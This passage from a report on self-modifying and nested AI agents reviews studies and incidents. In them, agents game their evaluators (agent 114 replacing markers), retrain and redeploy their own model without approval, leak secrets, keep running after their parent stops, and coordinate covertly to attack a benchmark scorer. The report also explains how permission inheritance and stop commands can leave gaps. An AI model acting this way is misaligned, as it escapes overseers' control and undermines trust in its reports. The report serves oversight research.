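where dₗ is how far layer l has moved and αₗ is how much that layer matters for safety. An overseer sees only part of D, such as edits to the instruction file, and the danger grows when the total change increases much faster than that part.

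Tallam's first experiment gives a small example of a self-description that doesn't match the agent's behaviour. After Tallam restored the agent's cautious self-description but kept its memories, 68% of its shift towards quick, decisive answers remained. The second model also scored how well the answers matched the self-description in force at the time. The agent scored 7.0 both before and after the original edit, because its behaviour had changed along with the text. After the restoration, the score fell to 3.6. Anyone who checked only the file at that point would have wrongly concluded that the agent was as cautious as before.

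In that experiment, Tallam edited the self-description, and the agent decided which interactions to remember. A second experiment is further from self-modification because Tallam also wrote the memory. The memory consisted of 50 short questions and answers about software, unrelated to the test tasks.

Two models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered ten questions three times under each of four conditions, for 240 answers in all. No second model judged the answers. Instead, Tallam used software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and measured how far each answer was from the original agent's answer to the same question. The main result was a ratio:

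H = distance with the instructions restored and the memory kept / distance with the edited instructions and the memory

The ratio is 0 if restoring the instructions restored the original answers, and 1 if it made no difference. It averaged 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku.

Tallam cautions that these results may support the first experiment less strongly than they appear to. For GPT-4o mini, the average distance was 0.153 with the edited instructions alone, and 0.149 with the original instructions and the 50 irrelevant notes. So the notes may have moved the answers only by making the context longer and different, without preserving anything from the edited instructions. Tallam plans a larger experiment with 2,700 answers, including a condition that replaces the memory with meaningless filler.

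Whichever explanation is right, if the model's weights haven't changed, restoring the instructions and clearing the notes gives it the same input as before, so developers have good reason to save an agent's memory along with its code whenever it passes a test. Tallam also advises overseers to base how often they review an agent on the deepest layer that is changing. Checking the instruction file every day is of limited use if the agent rewrites its memory every hour and nobody checks the memory until the end of the month.

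### Contamination that outlasts its source

Two security studies from August and September 2026 tested whether harmful material could still affect a self-modifying agent after people had removed the material. In both, the model's weights stayed fixed while the agent changed other parts of itself.

Roesner and Kohno let three coding agents improve themselves with a contaminated benchmark as the evaluator. The agents were Hyperagents, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), and a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with altered internal instructions. The researchers then checked whether later versions wrote a particular kind of insecure code on ordinary tasks. On a set of related tasks, none of the starting versions wrote such code in 15 attempts.

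One contaminated agent from each system continued to improve itself with a different benchmark, which tested whether the effect lasted. The table shows how many of 30 answers were still insecure.

| System and model | Clean benchmark | General security benchmark | Benchmark aimed at this contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered Darwin Gödel Machine, Qwen3.5-397B | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 30 | 0 |
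| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Going back to a clean benchmark did almost nothing, because the clean tasks gave the agents no reason to remove the insecure part. The general security benchmark did no better, even though the researchers had added a task on this weakness. Only a benchmark they designed with full knowledge of the contamination made a clear difference, and a developer who has just discovered a problem may not have that knowledge.

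The zeros for Hyperagents and SICA have different causes. Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction completely, while SICA kept a more limited form of it that could still affect the agent's behaviour on tasks the 30 answers didn't cover.

Some defences helped. The researchers gave SICA an extra model to veto insecure changes. In the first round, this model approved a harmful change, and half the test answers were then insecure. In the second round, it objected, and all the answers became safe. An instruction to make only general improvements also seems to have given the unaltered Darwin Gödel Machine some protection, although its designers had not written that instruction for security. Roesner and Kohno cite experiments by Shi and colleagues in which even limited supervision by simulated people substantially reduced the loss of safety.

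In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save the tools they write in a shared skill library. They planted malicious skills in the library and tested six models on 153 programming tasks. The agents added a new malicious skill of their own in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. By the end, the libraries contained roughly five to nine times as many malicious skills as the researchers had planted.

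The researchers also ran a five-round test in which they removed the original malicious skills. Three of the six models kept producing malicious ones. The worst did so in 68% of fifth-round tasks, because copies the agent had written remained in the library. A fixed instruction from the person deploying the agent cut the rate to 6.7% or less, with no statistically significant loss in completed tasks. Wu and colleagues describe this as a soft control that depends on the model, so they combine it with a gate that quarantines new skills.

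Both studies suggest that rolling back an agent that changes itself is harder than rolling back a typical bad software update. If the maintenance agent reads a harmful package on Monday and writes three new tools by Friday, removing the package will not repair the tools. The developer would have to restore a complete copy from before Monday or find everything the agent had made since.

### How much this says about agents in use

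All of these researchers were looking for failures, and several designed tasks to produce them. Most of the agents ran in containers and could affect only test systems. The experiments show that safety can decline when an agent changes itself, but not how often this happens in normal use or how much harm follows. Agents that run for months with real users may make other mistakes, and experienced developers may prevent many of the ones seen in these tests.

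Only the self-training experiments changed the model's weights, so there is much less evidence about agents that change their weights repeatedly while they work. Agents with fixed weights are probably easier to restore, since a developer can put back their files and notes.

Zhang and colleagues compared their agents with human-designed ones, but only by their scores on programming tasks. None of the studies compared the two kinds of agent on safety, so it is hard to say how much of the decline comes from agents changing themselves and how much would occur whenever someone improves performance without testing safety. The experiments measured refusals, harmful actions, insecure code and changes in the style of answers. They did not test whether an agent that had stopped when told to would still stop after modifying itself, which matters to anyone who wants to begin with a verified loop.

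Even with these limits, it is unsafe to assume that a safety check remains valid after an agent changes. One good counterexample would be enough to show this, and there are now several, involving different systems and kinds of change. But in nearly every case the researchers found the problem by running another test, so the results support retesting after changes at least as strongly as they support a ban.

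### Cases where safety improved

Self-modification can also make an agent safer. Agent 96 in the Darwin Gödel Machine reduced fake tool use without cheating, and Hyperagents removed a harmful instruction from its own code. In both cases, the evaluator rewarded the improvement the researchers wanted. Agent 114 shows that including safety in the score isn't enough if an agent can interfere with the measurement, but an agent has no reason to preserve safety if the score leaves it out.

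Some newer methods consider safety when deciding which changes to keep. *Masked Erosion* (2026) describes one, called SHE, that accepts a safety edit only if safety improves and the agent remains just as useful. The paper itself is about how agents can lose safeguards that a score barely measures, even when each accepted change looks harmless.

Suppose the maintenance agent has an instruction to ask before deleting a booking, but its current model would ask anyway. Removing the instruction shortens the prompt and changes no test results. If the developer later switches to a cheaper model that asks only when instructed, the agent will delete bookings without asking. Testing the agent after every edit would not catch this, because the missing instruction has no effect until the model changes. One gate in the paper restores the parent's safety text whenever it checks a new version, which would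 keep the instruction.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a correct final program doesn't show that earlier versions ran safely. If the agent's fourth version breaks a permission check and its sixth repairs it, a test of the sixth will pass even if the fourth and fifth damaged the live bookings. The paper therefore treats producing a repair and protecting the system until the repair is ready as separate tasks.

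*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* calls it an open question whether an agent could keep itself safe when no human input reaches its goals, feedback, updates or actions. Some safety-oriented methods come close to removing human input, but they rely on a teacher that people fixed in advance to propose changes. They do not test the case that most worries supporters of postponement, in which the agent also supplies the feedback it uses to judge its own changes.

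## Child agents in running systems

The experiments on self-modification don't show whether overseers can still see and control agents that other agents start. Several products now let agents start other agents, and their makers publish the rules in some detail. The rules matter to the tennis club's developer once the maintenance agent creates a child to watch for new package releases, because she set up the permissions, spending limit and stop command with only the parent in mind.

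### How Claude Code came to allow nesting

Anthropic initially let only the main conversation in Claude Code start subagents, and later let subagents start their own. According to *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, an article by Claude Fast, a company that sells add-ons for the product, Anthropic's documentation still contained the original restriction in three places in June 2026. One of them said the restriction "prevents infinite nesting".

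By then the documentation was out of date. On 9 June, Anthropic's Boris Cherny had released a version in which subagents could start their own subagents, up to five levels deep. He described the purpose as "agents kicking off agents as a way to better manage context" and presented the five-level cap as a starting point. For example, a subagent investigating a fault can now hand a long search of the server logs to its own subagent.

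Nesting was postponed without a published condition for allowing it. The ban had a modest safety purpose, to prevent endless recursion, but it was lifted to get better work. Cherny's announcement, as Claude Fast quotes it, doesn't mention a test that nesting had to pass first.

Anthropic already had some of the means of oversight in place. In two earlier releases, it had added each subagent's identifier and its parent's to the records of what the subagent did, so a developer who collects those records can display a nested run as a tree. People who favour postponement would want oversight to come before nesting, although it isn't clear that Anthropic delayed nesting for that reason. The June release also fixed a bug in which the agent panel kept listing a background subagent as active after someone stopped a nested agent below it.

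Anthropic has since lowered the five-level cap to a default of three levels below the main conversation, according to its current manual. The owner can change this number, and setting it to 1 turns nesting off. Claude Fast found no setting for changing the original cap. The manual gives no reason for the lower default. Cost, poor work at the deepest levels and trouble with control are all possible explanations, so the change isn't evidence that nesting had gone wrong.

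Claude Code removes the tool for starting subagents from agents at the depth limit, so they have to do their work themselves. This is more reliable than telling an agent not to start children, but it blocks only children started with that tool. An agent could still start a separate Claude Code session from the command line, and that session would presumably count its own levels from zero.

### Why a depth limit is not enough

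OpenClaw, a program for running agents that people can reach through chat channels, allows five levels of nested sub-agents by default, according to its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. The figures for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are from Claude Fast as of June 2026.

| | Claude Code | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of child agents by default | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Whether the owner can change this | Yes | Yes, from 1 to 5 | Yes |
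| Default limit on agents at one time | 20 subagents in a session | 5 active children for each agent session | 6 threads |

A depth limit keeps a chain of agents from growing forever, but each agent in the chain may have many children. In OpenClaw, the main agent can have five active children, each of those can have five more, and so on down to the fifth level. If every agent used its full allowance, the number of children running or waiting to run would be

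5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905

The software would allow that many child agents, though the computer would probably fail long before then. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* explains that these limits apply to each session that starts children, not to the whole installation. An owner can lower the maximum to 30 by reducing the depth to two.

OpenClaw restricts what agents can do at each level. Agents in the middle get tools to start child agents, list them and read their history, but those at the last level get none of these tools.

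In Claude Code, the limit of 20 subagents running at once covers the whole session, so extra levels don't multiply it. However, the parent can resume a finished subagent even when 20 are already running, and the limit doesn't apply in ultracode mode. Claude Code also doesn't limit the total number of subagents in a session, so a parent that starts one child at a time, waiting for each to finish, could continue indefinitely without breaking either limit. Claude Fast mentions earlier fixes for runaway spawning in Claude Code but describes no incident, so it is unclear how often this happens or how much money it wastes.

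### Knowing whose child it is

When an unfamiliar agent starts emailing the club's members, the developer needs to know which agent started it and on whose behalf. She shouldn't have to rely on the child agent to tell her, because its account may be wrong or deceptive. OpenClaw records the parent, the exact session, and whether the request came from the owner, and an agent can't supply these facts when it starts a child. In applications built on Claude Code's software kit, each message from a subagent includes a reference to the call that started it, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*.

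A name is a poor substitute for such a record because a parent can reuse it. If Claude messaged an agent earlier in the conversation and a newer agent has since taken its name, Claude Code does not deliver the next message to that name and reports which agent now has it.

Losing track of a child's identity can also make the child harder to stop. If OpenClaw's records don't show which agent owns a child, a request to stop that child returns an explanation and leaves it running. This prevents the software from ending somebody else's work by mistake, but the developer then has to investigate by hand, possibly while the emails continue.

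### Which permissions a child inherits

If a child agent has more permissions than its parent, the parent can use it to get around its own limits. In Claude Code, a subagent normally runs in the same permission mode as the main conversation, which determines what it must ask permission to do. The subagent's definition file can set a different mode, but whether that setting takes effect depends on the main conversation.

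In Claude Code, if the main conversation accepts file edits automatically, so does every subagent, even one whose definition requires approval. If the main conversation requires approval for each edit, a definition can still let a subagent edit files without it. A maintenance agent that could write subagent definition files might therefore create a child with more freedom than it has, so the developer should review those files as carefully as permission rules. However, a subagent can skip all permission prompts only if the main conversation does too.

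Permissions can also spread from a child agent to its parent. When a background subagent asks to do something, the developer can approve it once or for the rest of the session. Approval for the session also applies to the main conversation, so she may give the parent a permission she meant only for one child.

Instructions are less dependable than permission rules. A subagent usually starts without the parent's conversation, and the parent passes on only the prompt it writes for the task. Most subagents also load the project's instruction files, but two built-in research subagents don't, and a subagent's definition can exclude most of these files. If the developer says in conversation that nobody should touch the payments folder, the child won't get that instruction unless the parent repeats it. A permission rule that blocks the command for changing the folder applies to both agents.

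#### Changes made after the child has started

OpenClaw can give an agent different tools depending on who is writing to it. For example, the club might let coaches, but not ordinary members, ask the maintenance agent to move bookings. When a coach's request leads the agent to start a child, OpenClaw gives the child a copy of the rules that apply to that coach at the time. If the developer later changes a rule, the effect on the child depends on which rule she changes.

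| Change the developer makes | Effect on a child that is already running |
|---|---|
| Stops coaches from using the booking tool | None, until a new message from an outside chat makes OpenClaw look up the current rules |
| Takes the tool away from the agent, or from every agent | The child loses it |
| Tightens the sandbox | The tighter limits apply to the child |
| Lowers the depth limit | A child at or below the new limit loses its tools for starting others |

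The child has no sender of its own, so the copy gives OpenClaw a basis for deciding what the child may do. But a developer who discovers that a coach has been abusing the booking tool would naturally withdraw the coaches' access first, and that is the only change in the table that doesn't affect the child. To cut off the child's access too, she would have to remove the tool more widely or stop the child.

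An OpenClaw child can use the credentials stored for its own agent and fall back on the set that all agents share. No setting turns this fallback off. If a credential is in the shared set, leaving it out of an agent's folder doesn't stop the child from using it, so the developer should share only credentials she would trust every agent with.

### Budgets that multiply

The effect of a spending limit depends on whether children share it or each receive a copy. Suppose the maintenance agent has a $5 limit and starts four children, each of which starts four more, and each of those starts another four. There are now 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 children. If every agent has its own $5 limit, the parent and children can spend $425 in total. If they share the parent's limit, they can spend only $5 in total, however many children there are.

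Claude Code partly follows the second approach, because a subagent's requests count towards the same usage limits as the main conversation. The developer can also set a maximum number of turns for each subagent. But reaching this maximum only pauses the subagent, because the parent receives the unfinished work and can resume the subagent.

### What reaches the overseer

Because a Claude Code subagent returns only a summary, details can be lost when subagents are nested. In an ordinary terminal session with three levels of subagents, the third reports to the second and the second to the first, and only the first one's summary reaches the main conversation. The main agent may shorten it again. If the third-level agent changed a file it shouldn't have touched, the developer will learn of it from the conversation only if every agent above it passed that on. OpenClaw also passes results up one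 level at a time.

When a subagent finishes successfully, its row disappears from the panel at once and from the task list after about 30 seconds. The developer can still open the saved transcripts, but she has to know there is a reason to.

OpenClaw's list has a different weakness because it keeps counting an unfinished child as active when the software can't confirm that anything is still running it. The software normally stops counting the child after two hours, or later if the child's own time limit is longer. OpenClaw warns that these counts don't prove that a child is still running.

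A child's report can also mislead its parent. The report might repeat web page text that imitates an order from the user. Claude Code scans each report for such imitations and for mentions of the settings that turn off permission prompts. It marks what it finds and labels the report as coming from a subagent, without the user's authority. This protects against false orders, but it doesn't detect when a child has described its own work incorrectly.

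### What a stop command reaches

OpenClaw's harness provides the function for stopping child agents, so the function doesn't depend on the parent's motives, unlike in the ideal agent that Soares and colleagues studied. But what happens to the children depends on how the parent stops.

| What happens to the parent | What happens to its children |
|---|---|
| A person types the stop command in its chat | OpenClaw cancels the active children and their descendants |
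| A program stops one named run | OpenClaw cancels the children of that run and their descendants |
| A program sends the ordinary chat-abort command without naming a run | They keep running |
| The parent finishes its work or runs out of time | They keep running |
| A person resets the whole conversation | OpenClaw cancels the unfinished ones, and the reset fails if it can't |

The third row is the easiest to get wrong. A developer who writes a small emergency-stop program could test it on the parent, see the parent stop, and conclude that it works. She has to test it while the parent has children running to find out whether it stops them too.

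Even the full stop command does not end a command that a child has deliberately started in the background, such as a script that checks for new packages every hour. The script is not an agent, but it could continue to send requests or change files after every agent has stopped.

OpenClaw's stop command reports how many child agents stopped and how many did not, and it treats an incomplete cancellation as an error. Without this report, a developer could easily assume the agents had stopped when the system had only acknowledged the request.

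### Children with no end date

A child agent should end at some point even if nobody stops it. According to a May 2026 copy of its documentation, OpenClaw sets no time limit on a child unless the parent or the owner chooses one. Children also keep running after the parent finishes, so a child with an open-ended task, such as searching for new releases, can outlast its parent without anyone having decided that it should.

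A child agent can also survive a restart. OpenClaw resumes interrupted children from their saved sessions, but first checks that the person who originally authorised the work still has the necessary access. This check can end a child's authority, but only if the developer has removed that person's access in the meantime.

The simplest protection is a time limit. OpenClaw's sample configuration uses 15 minutes, which is long enough for many delegated tasks and short enough to limit the damage from a forgotten child. That limit wouldn't suit an agent that has to watch for new packages all year. For that, the developer could have an ordinary scheduled job start a fresh child every morning and end it once it has checked the day's releases. Each child would start with the current instructions and permissions, and she could stop the checks by deleting the job. A new child wouldn't have the previous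 day's information unless she also gave it a memory, but checking for releases hardly needs one.

Some work does call for persistent child agents. *Sub-agents*, by the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, recommends them for open-ended collections of long-lived things, such as chats and documents. Each child has its own database, and the parent coordinates who can reach the child and when it begins and ends. A tennis club could use this to give every member a booking assistant that remembers their preferences. The developer would then have hundreds of persistent children and would have to decide what happens to an assistant when its member leaves the club.

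### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found during six days at OpenAI for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Gertler and colleagues took their findings about falsified logs from this investigation.

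OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into in the intended way, which left many agents with an impossible task, and they looked for ways to cheat.

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software packages through the same internal repository. Some discovered that they could create folders there and that other agents could read the folder names. About 1,200 agents used the repository as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked.

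Wijk and colleagues describe these as parallel agents that OpenAI launched in separate sandboxes, not as agents that had started one another. The case therefore provides evidence about supervising many agents at once, but little evidence about the dangers of spawning. A limit on spawn depth would have made no difference, because no agent needed to create a child to get help.

It does show how agents can delegate work without being parent and child. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated in the first agent's assignments. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have interpreted such requests as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. This could explain why they complied, but the investigators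 did not examine it.

Claude Code's rules let a subagent accept direction from the agent that launched it, but no message from any agent counts as the user's approval. Such a rule could stop one agent from authorising another, provided all messages pass through the harness. The ExploitGym agents, however, communicated through folder names in a package repository, where nothing checked for permission.

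#### How the work outlasted individual agents

Several limits on individual agents did not constrain the group as a whole. The agent that started the main message board had little of its budget left when another agent appeared with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent its notes to the second, which continued the research and became the coordinator. The project could continue as long as any agent had budget left.

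Just before submitting their answers, some agents left behind small scripts called trip-wires. When the scorer read the secret string, the script sent information about the scorer to the message board, even though the agent that wrote it was no longer running. Trip-wires were simple programs rather than child agents, but they had much the same effect as a persistent child.

Deleting the messages did not help for long either. On 4 July, before the attack, the repository failed under heavy agent traffic, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a new copy of the repository, which erased an earlier board. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were leaving messages for one another again.

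Identity was a problem even for the agents. On 13 July one of them reported that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys, and at least 19 of them published a key. Signatures could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but nothing outside the board established who held the key. At least one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature. It is therefore better for the harness to record identity than to leave this to the agents.

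The attack slowed when a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, including every one the investigators' analysis identified as a leading coordinator. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process ended them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents' access on 13 July.

#### The investigators' own child agents

Wijk and colleagues also used real child agents in their investigation. They had about 1,300 transcripts to analyze, most of them extremely long, so they gave much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large trees of subagents. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of reports.

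The investigators checked what they could by hand but missed some errors for a while. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One reported that an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive.

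Wijk and colleagues don't say whether these errors came from the agents at the top of the trees or from their children, and a single agent might have made the same ones. They also say they couldn't have done the investigation in the time they had without this help. But three experienced researchers who were looking for misbehaviour, and who knew their agents were unreliable, still had to take much of the analysis on trust. A developer who runs one busy agent and reads a summary at the end of the day will probably check far less.

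## Whether a postponement holds, and what it costs

In the Hugging Face incident, agents got help from one another even though nobody had given them the power to start child agents. A developer who postpones self-modification faces a similar problem, because an agent may find another way to change itself. If she does prevent it, she gives up whatever the agent would have gained by changing itself.

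### Improvements that an agent builds outside itself

The LessWrong entry on KANSI warns that intending to build an AI that doesn't improve itself is not enough. It compares such an AI to humans, who can't rewrite how their brains do arithmetic. People wanted to think about arithmetic differently, so they built calculators from the materials around them. An AI that can't change its own reasoning, but would prefer to reason differently, might do something similar.

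The maintenance agent could do this without breaking any obvious rule. Suppose its harness is read-only and it can't start child agents. It often struggles to work out which bookings overlap, so it writes a program that finds them and recommends a repair. It saves the program in the website's repository with the rest of its work, and from then on it runs the program and follows the recommendation. Many of the agent's decisions now depend on a program that nobody tested as part of the agent, even though the agent's own code hasn't changed and the program isn't a child agent.

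This gap is harder to close than the one left by child agents, because the agent's job is to write programs, and the developer can't take away its access to the repository without ending that work. She can test the agent together with the current repository instead of a clean copy, which would at least show how the program affects the agent's behaviour. According to the LessWrong entry, a much more capable AI might need constant supervision, and some cases would still slip through. The entry's conclusion is that people who want a non-self-improving AI probably still have to study reflective stability, so that the AI's actual reasoning isn't too far from the reasoning it would choose.

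For today's agents, banning every helper program would probably do more harm than good. The warning matters most for a system that has strong reasons to get around its limits and the skill to do so.

### A repair that replaced the agent's own model

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI lab Irregular in September 2026, describes a more direct failure. Irregular ran one open-weights model (one whose weights anyone can download) in two roles. One instance powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both loaded the same stored weights.

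The application translated plain-language requests into kelp, a query language that the researchers had invented. At first, it got none of the test queries right. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* adds that the model came from Alibaba's Qwen family and that the request mentioned full access to the command line. The request did not mention training. But the agent had access to the application's code, the test tools, the training software and the weights, and it could put a new model into service.

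The agent decided that the shared model was the cause. It trained the model further and replaced the old version, which changed both the application and every later instance of the agent.

That diagnosis was reasonable, since a model can't be expected to write a language it has never seen, and further training is a standard remedy. But the agent didn't ask anyone before replacing a component that other services depended on.

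Irregular found that the environment strongly affected whether agents chose this repair. Agents were more likely to propose it when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was an obvious way to fix the application itself. Capable models proposed training even when nothing in the task or the repository suggested it, although they were less reliable at completing the whole update. A developer could therefore lower the risk by giving the agent an easier repair, such as a reference page on kelp for the application to read, but this might not prevent retraining.

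The new model also had effects nobody had asked for. Irregular had planted six invented values in the training data, and the model could later reproduce three of them (a fake API key, an email address and a home address) without access to the original source. In another test, the agent's retraining removed a refusal that the researchers had trained into the model.

Irregular recommends that organizations decide whether changing the model is within the scope of a task, and that they have a process for evaluating and approving the resulting model. Permission to train and permission to deploy may each be sensible, but an agent that has both can make a lasting change that nobody authorized as a whole.

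The researchers set up the system to let the agent complete every step, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in a company that keeps its weights and its deployment system under separate permissions. The tennis club's maintenance agent couldn't do it if its model ran on another company's servers. Nobody had told Irregular's agent to leave the model alone, so the experiment is evidence of what can happen when the developer gives no instruction about it. A clear prohibition might have prevented it.

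### Telling an agent not to, and making sure it can't

Some systems rely on a written prohibition. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), an agent about to modify itself is instructed in its prompt to make one focused change and leave the tests and evaluation system alone. Such an instruction takes a minute to write, and a capable agent will probably follow it most of the time. But agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine replaced the markers despite an instruction not to.

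A study of secret-keeping gives a rough idea of how well instructions hold up under pressure. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports that researchers at AE Studio told coding agents to repair a pricing service while guarding a secret token. The agents could visit a forum where other agents had the solution, but to join they had to hand over the token and run a setup script. In 181 trials, agents leaked the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time, compared with 2% and 0% on ordinary forums. Of 43 agents that gave the token away to join the forum, only 8 told their users without being asked.

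Models differed a great deal, and one refused every such request in 50 trials. The study didn't involve self-modification, and the researchers deliberately tried to tempt the agents. Still, a rule against an agent editing its own code probably wouldn't hold much better than a rule against giving away a password.

The alternative is to remove the access the agent would need. In *SelfSearch* (2026), an agent may edit everything in its own repository, including its instructions and tools. The program that runs the loop is outside that repository, and the agent has no access to the grading either. The program fixes the model, the amount of reasoning and the limits on each run, and it records what the agent did. Because the limits cover the whole run, an agent that rewrites its instructions to call the model many times still has the same total allowance.

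An earlier system took fewer precautions of this kind. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, an agent with an overseer built from a second language model. The overseer watches for loops and departures from the task, and can cancel an agent's work. But SICA could also change the overseer's code. An agent that can do this might leave its overseer intact for a hundred rounds, but only because it had no reason to change it.

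Removing a tool also restricts an agent less than removing its access to whatever the tool changes. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities gave a model its own weights and a Python workspace with the training tools switched off. Training changes weights through many small automatic corrections, but weights are numbers in a file, so a program can also edit them directly. The model proposed edits, ran itself up to 20 times to test them, and submitted or withdrew each one.

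In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its score on 490 new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves, and nobody outside the group appears to have repeated the experiment. But even this small success means a developer can't rely on having uninstalled the training software. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) extends the method to agents that carry out long tasks in an environment, and reports that these agents completed more tasks in fewer steps.

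A developer who wants to postpone changes to the weights should make the stored weights read-only and keep the agent away from the system that deploys models. She can also compare a fingerprint of the model in use with that of the approved version. Even then, an agent that can copy the weights into its own workspace and has enough computing power to run them there can edit the copy and start it as a child agent.

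Direct edits do have one advantage for overseers. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* points out that each is an explicit change that people can read, test and undo. People can't tell from a list of altered numbers how the model will behave, but they can see exactly what to reverse. The Illinois researchers themselves want a person to approve every model that has modified itself.

### How much agents have gained by rewriting themselves

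People who oppose postponement can point to large gains on programming tests. Most of the evidence comes from SICA and three systems named after the Gödel machine. In all four, an agent edits its own harness while the model's weights stay fixed, but the systems differ in how they choose which version to edit next.

SICA picks the version with the best overall result so far, counting success for half of the total and low cost and speed for a quarter each. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high scores but keeps weaker versions in its archive. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, judge a version by how well its descendants do. For a version a, the estimate is

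successes of a and all its descendants / attempts by a and all its descendants

Suppose version A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its two children solve 3 of 10 each, while version B solves 4 of 10 and its two children solve 7 of 10 each. A's estimate is 12 out of 30, or 40%, and B's is 18 out of 30, or 60%. Darwin would probably edit A again, and Huxley would probably edit B.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed the evidence that the agent sees. Earlier systems usually showed the agent one failed attempt at one task. Mendel may also show it several of its own attempts at different tasks, or another version's attempt at the same task, so that it can tell a recurring weakness from a one-off failure.

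The table shows scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from public software projects for an agent to fix. Robeyns and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 models, and Liu and colleagues used Qwen3.6.

| System | Model | Tasks | Start | Best | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for reasoning | 50 | 17% | 53% | 15 rounds, at $1.58 to $2.70 per problem |
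| SICA | GPT-5 for edits, GPT-5 mini for tasks | 60 | 40% | 50% | Repeated errors after 360 of 800 attempts |
| Darwin | GPT-5 for edits, GPT-5 mini for tasks | 60 | 40% | 53.3% | 1,231 CPU-hours |
| Huxley | GPT-5 for edits, GPT-5 mini for tasks | 60 | 40% | 56.7% | 517 CPU-hours |
| Huxley | GPT-5 mini for tasks | 500 | 53.2% | 61.4% | 8,000 attempts |
| Huxley | Qwen3.6-35B | 60 | 68.3% | 73.3% | 93 hours on eight H100 GPUs |
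| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B | 60 | 68.3% | 78.3% | 96 hours on eight H100 GPUs |

Every system improved on its starting agent, but the differences between systems are less certain. Huxley's lead over Darwin is two tasks out of 60. SICA's score fell from 44% to 27% in its thirteenth round and rose to 53% in the next. If an agent would solve half of all such tasks, chance will typically move its score on 50 of them by about seven points, so the best score from many rounds probably overstates the agent's ability a little.

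Gains also look bigger when the starting agent is very weak. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes agents that predict whether a conference will accept a scientific paper. Their score rose from 0 to 0.710, but they started with a single call to a language model, and an established fixed system already scored 0.630. For a developer deciding whether to allow self-modification, the relevant gain is the 0.08 over the fixed system, since she could have installed that system instead.

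A test of an agent's present version is evidently a poor guide to how well its later versions will do, which should worry anyone who plans to approve changes one at a time. Wang and colleagues checked how well two measures of a version matched the best score that any of its descendants later reached. On the 60 tasks, the correlation was only 0.285 for the score that Darwin uses and 0.778 for Huxley's estimate, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. They measured programming skill, not safety.

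### Comparison with agents that people designed

To find out what a developer loses by keeping an agent's code fixed, we need to compare the self-modified agent with a good fixed agent that uses the same model. Wang and colleagues used SWE-agent as the fixed agent, a human-designed system that at the time led the official ranking on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks. Both agents used GPT-5 mini.

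Huxley's best agent solved 49.0% of the 300 tasks and SWE-agent 47.6%. But Huxley had improved itself on a set that included 93 of those tasks. On the other 207, the scores were 40.1% and 39.6%, a difference of one task. Huxley's starting agent had solved 34.8% of these. Self-modification therefore turned a mediocre agent into one about as good as the best that people had built, but a developer who already has SWE-agent would give up very little by postponing self-modification.

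Waiting for a better model may also help more than self-modification does. Liu and colleagues used the same 60 tasks as Wang and colleagues. With the newer Qwen3.6 model, their starting agent solved 68.3% of the tasks before it changed anything, while Huxley's best agent solved 56.7% with GPT-5 mini. But a newer model doesn't always do better in a given harness. The same starting agent solved only 45% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

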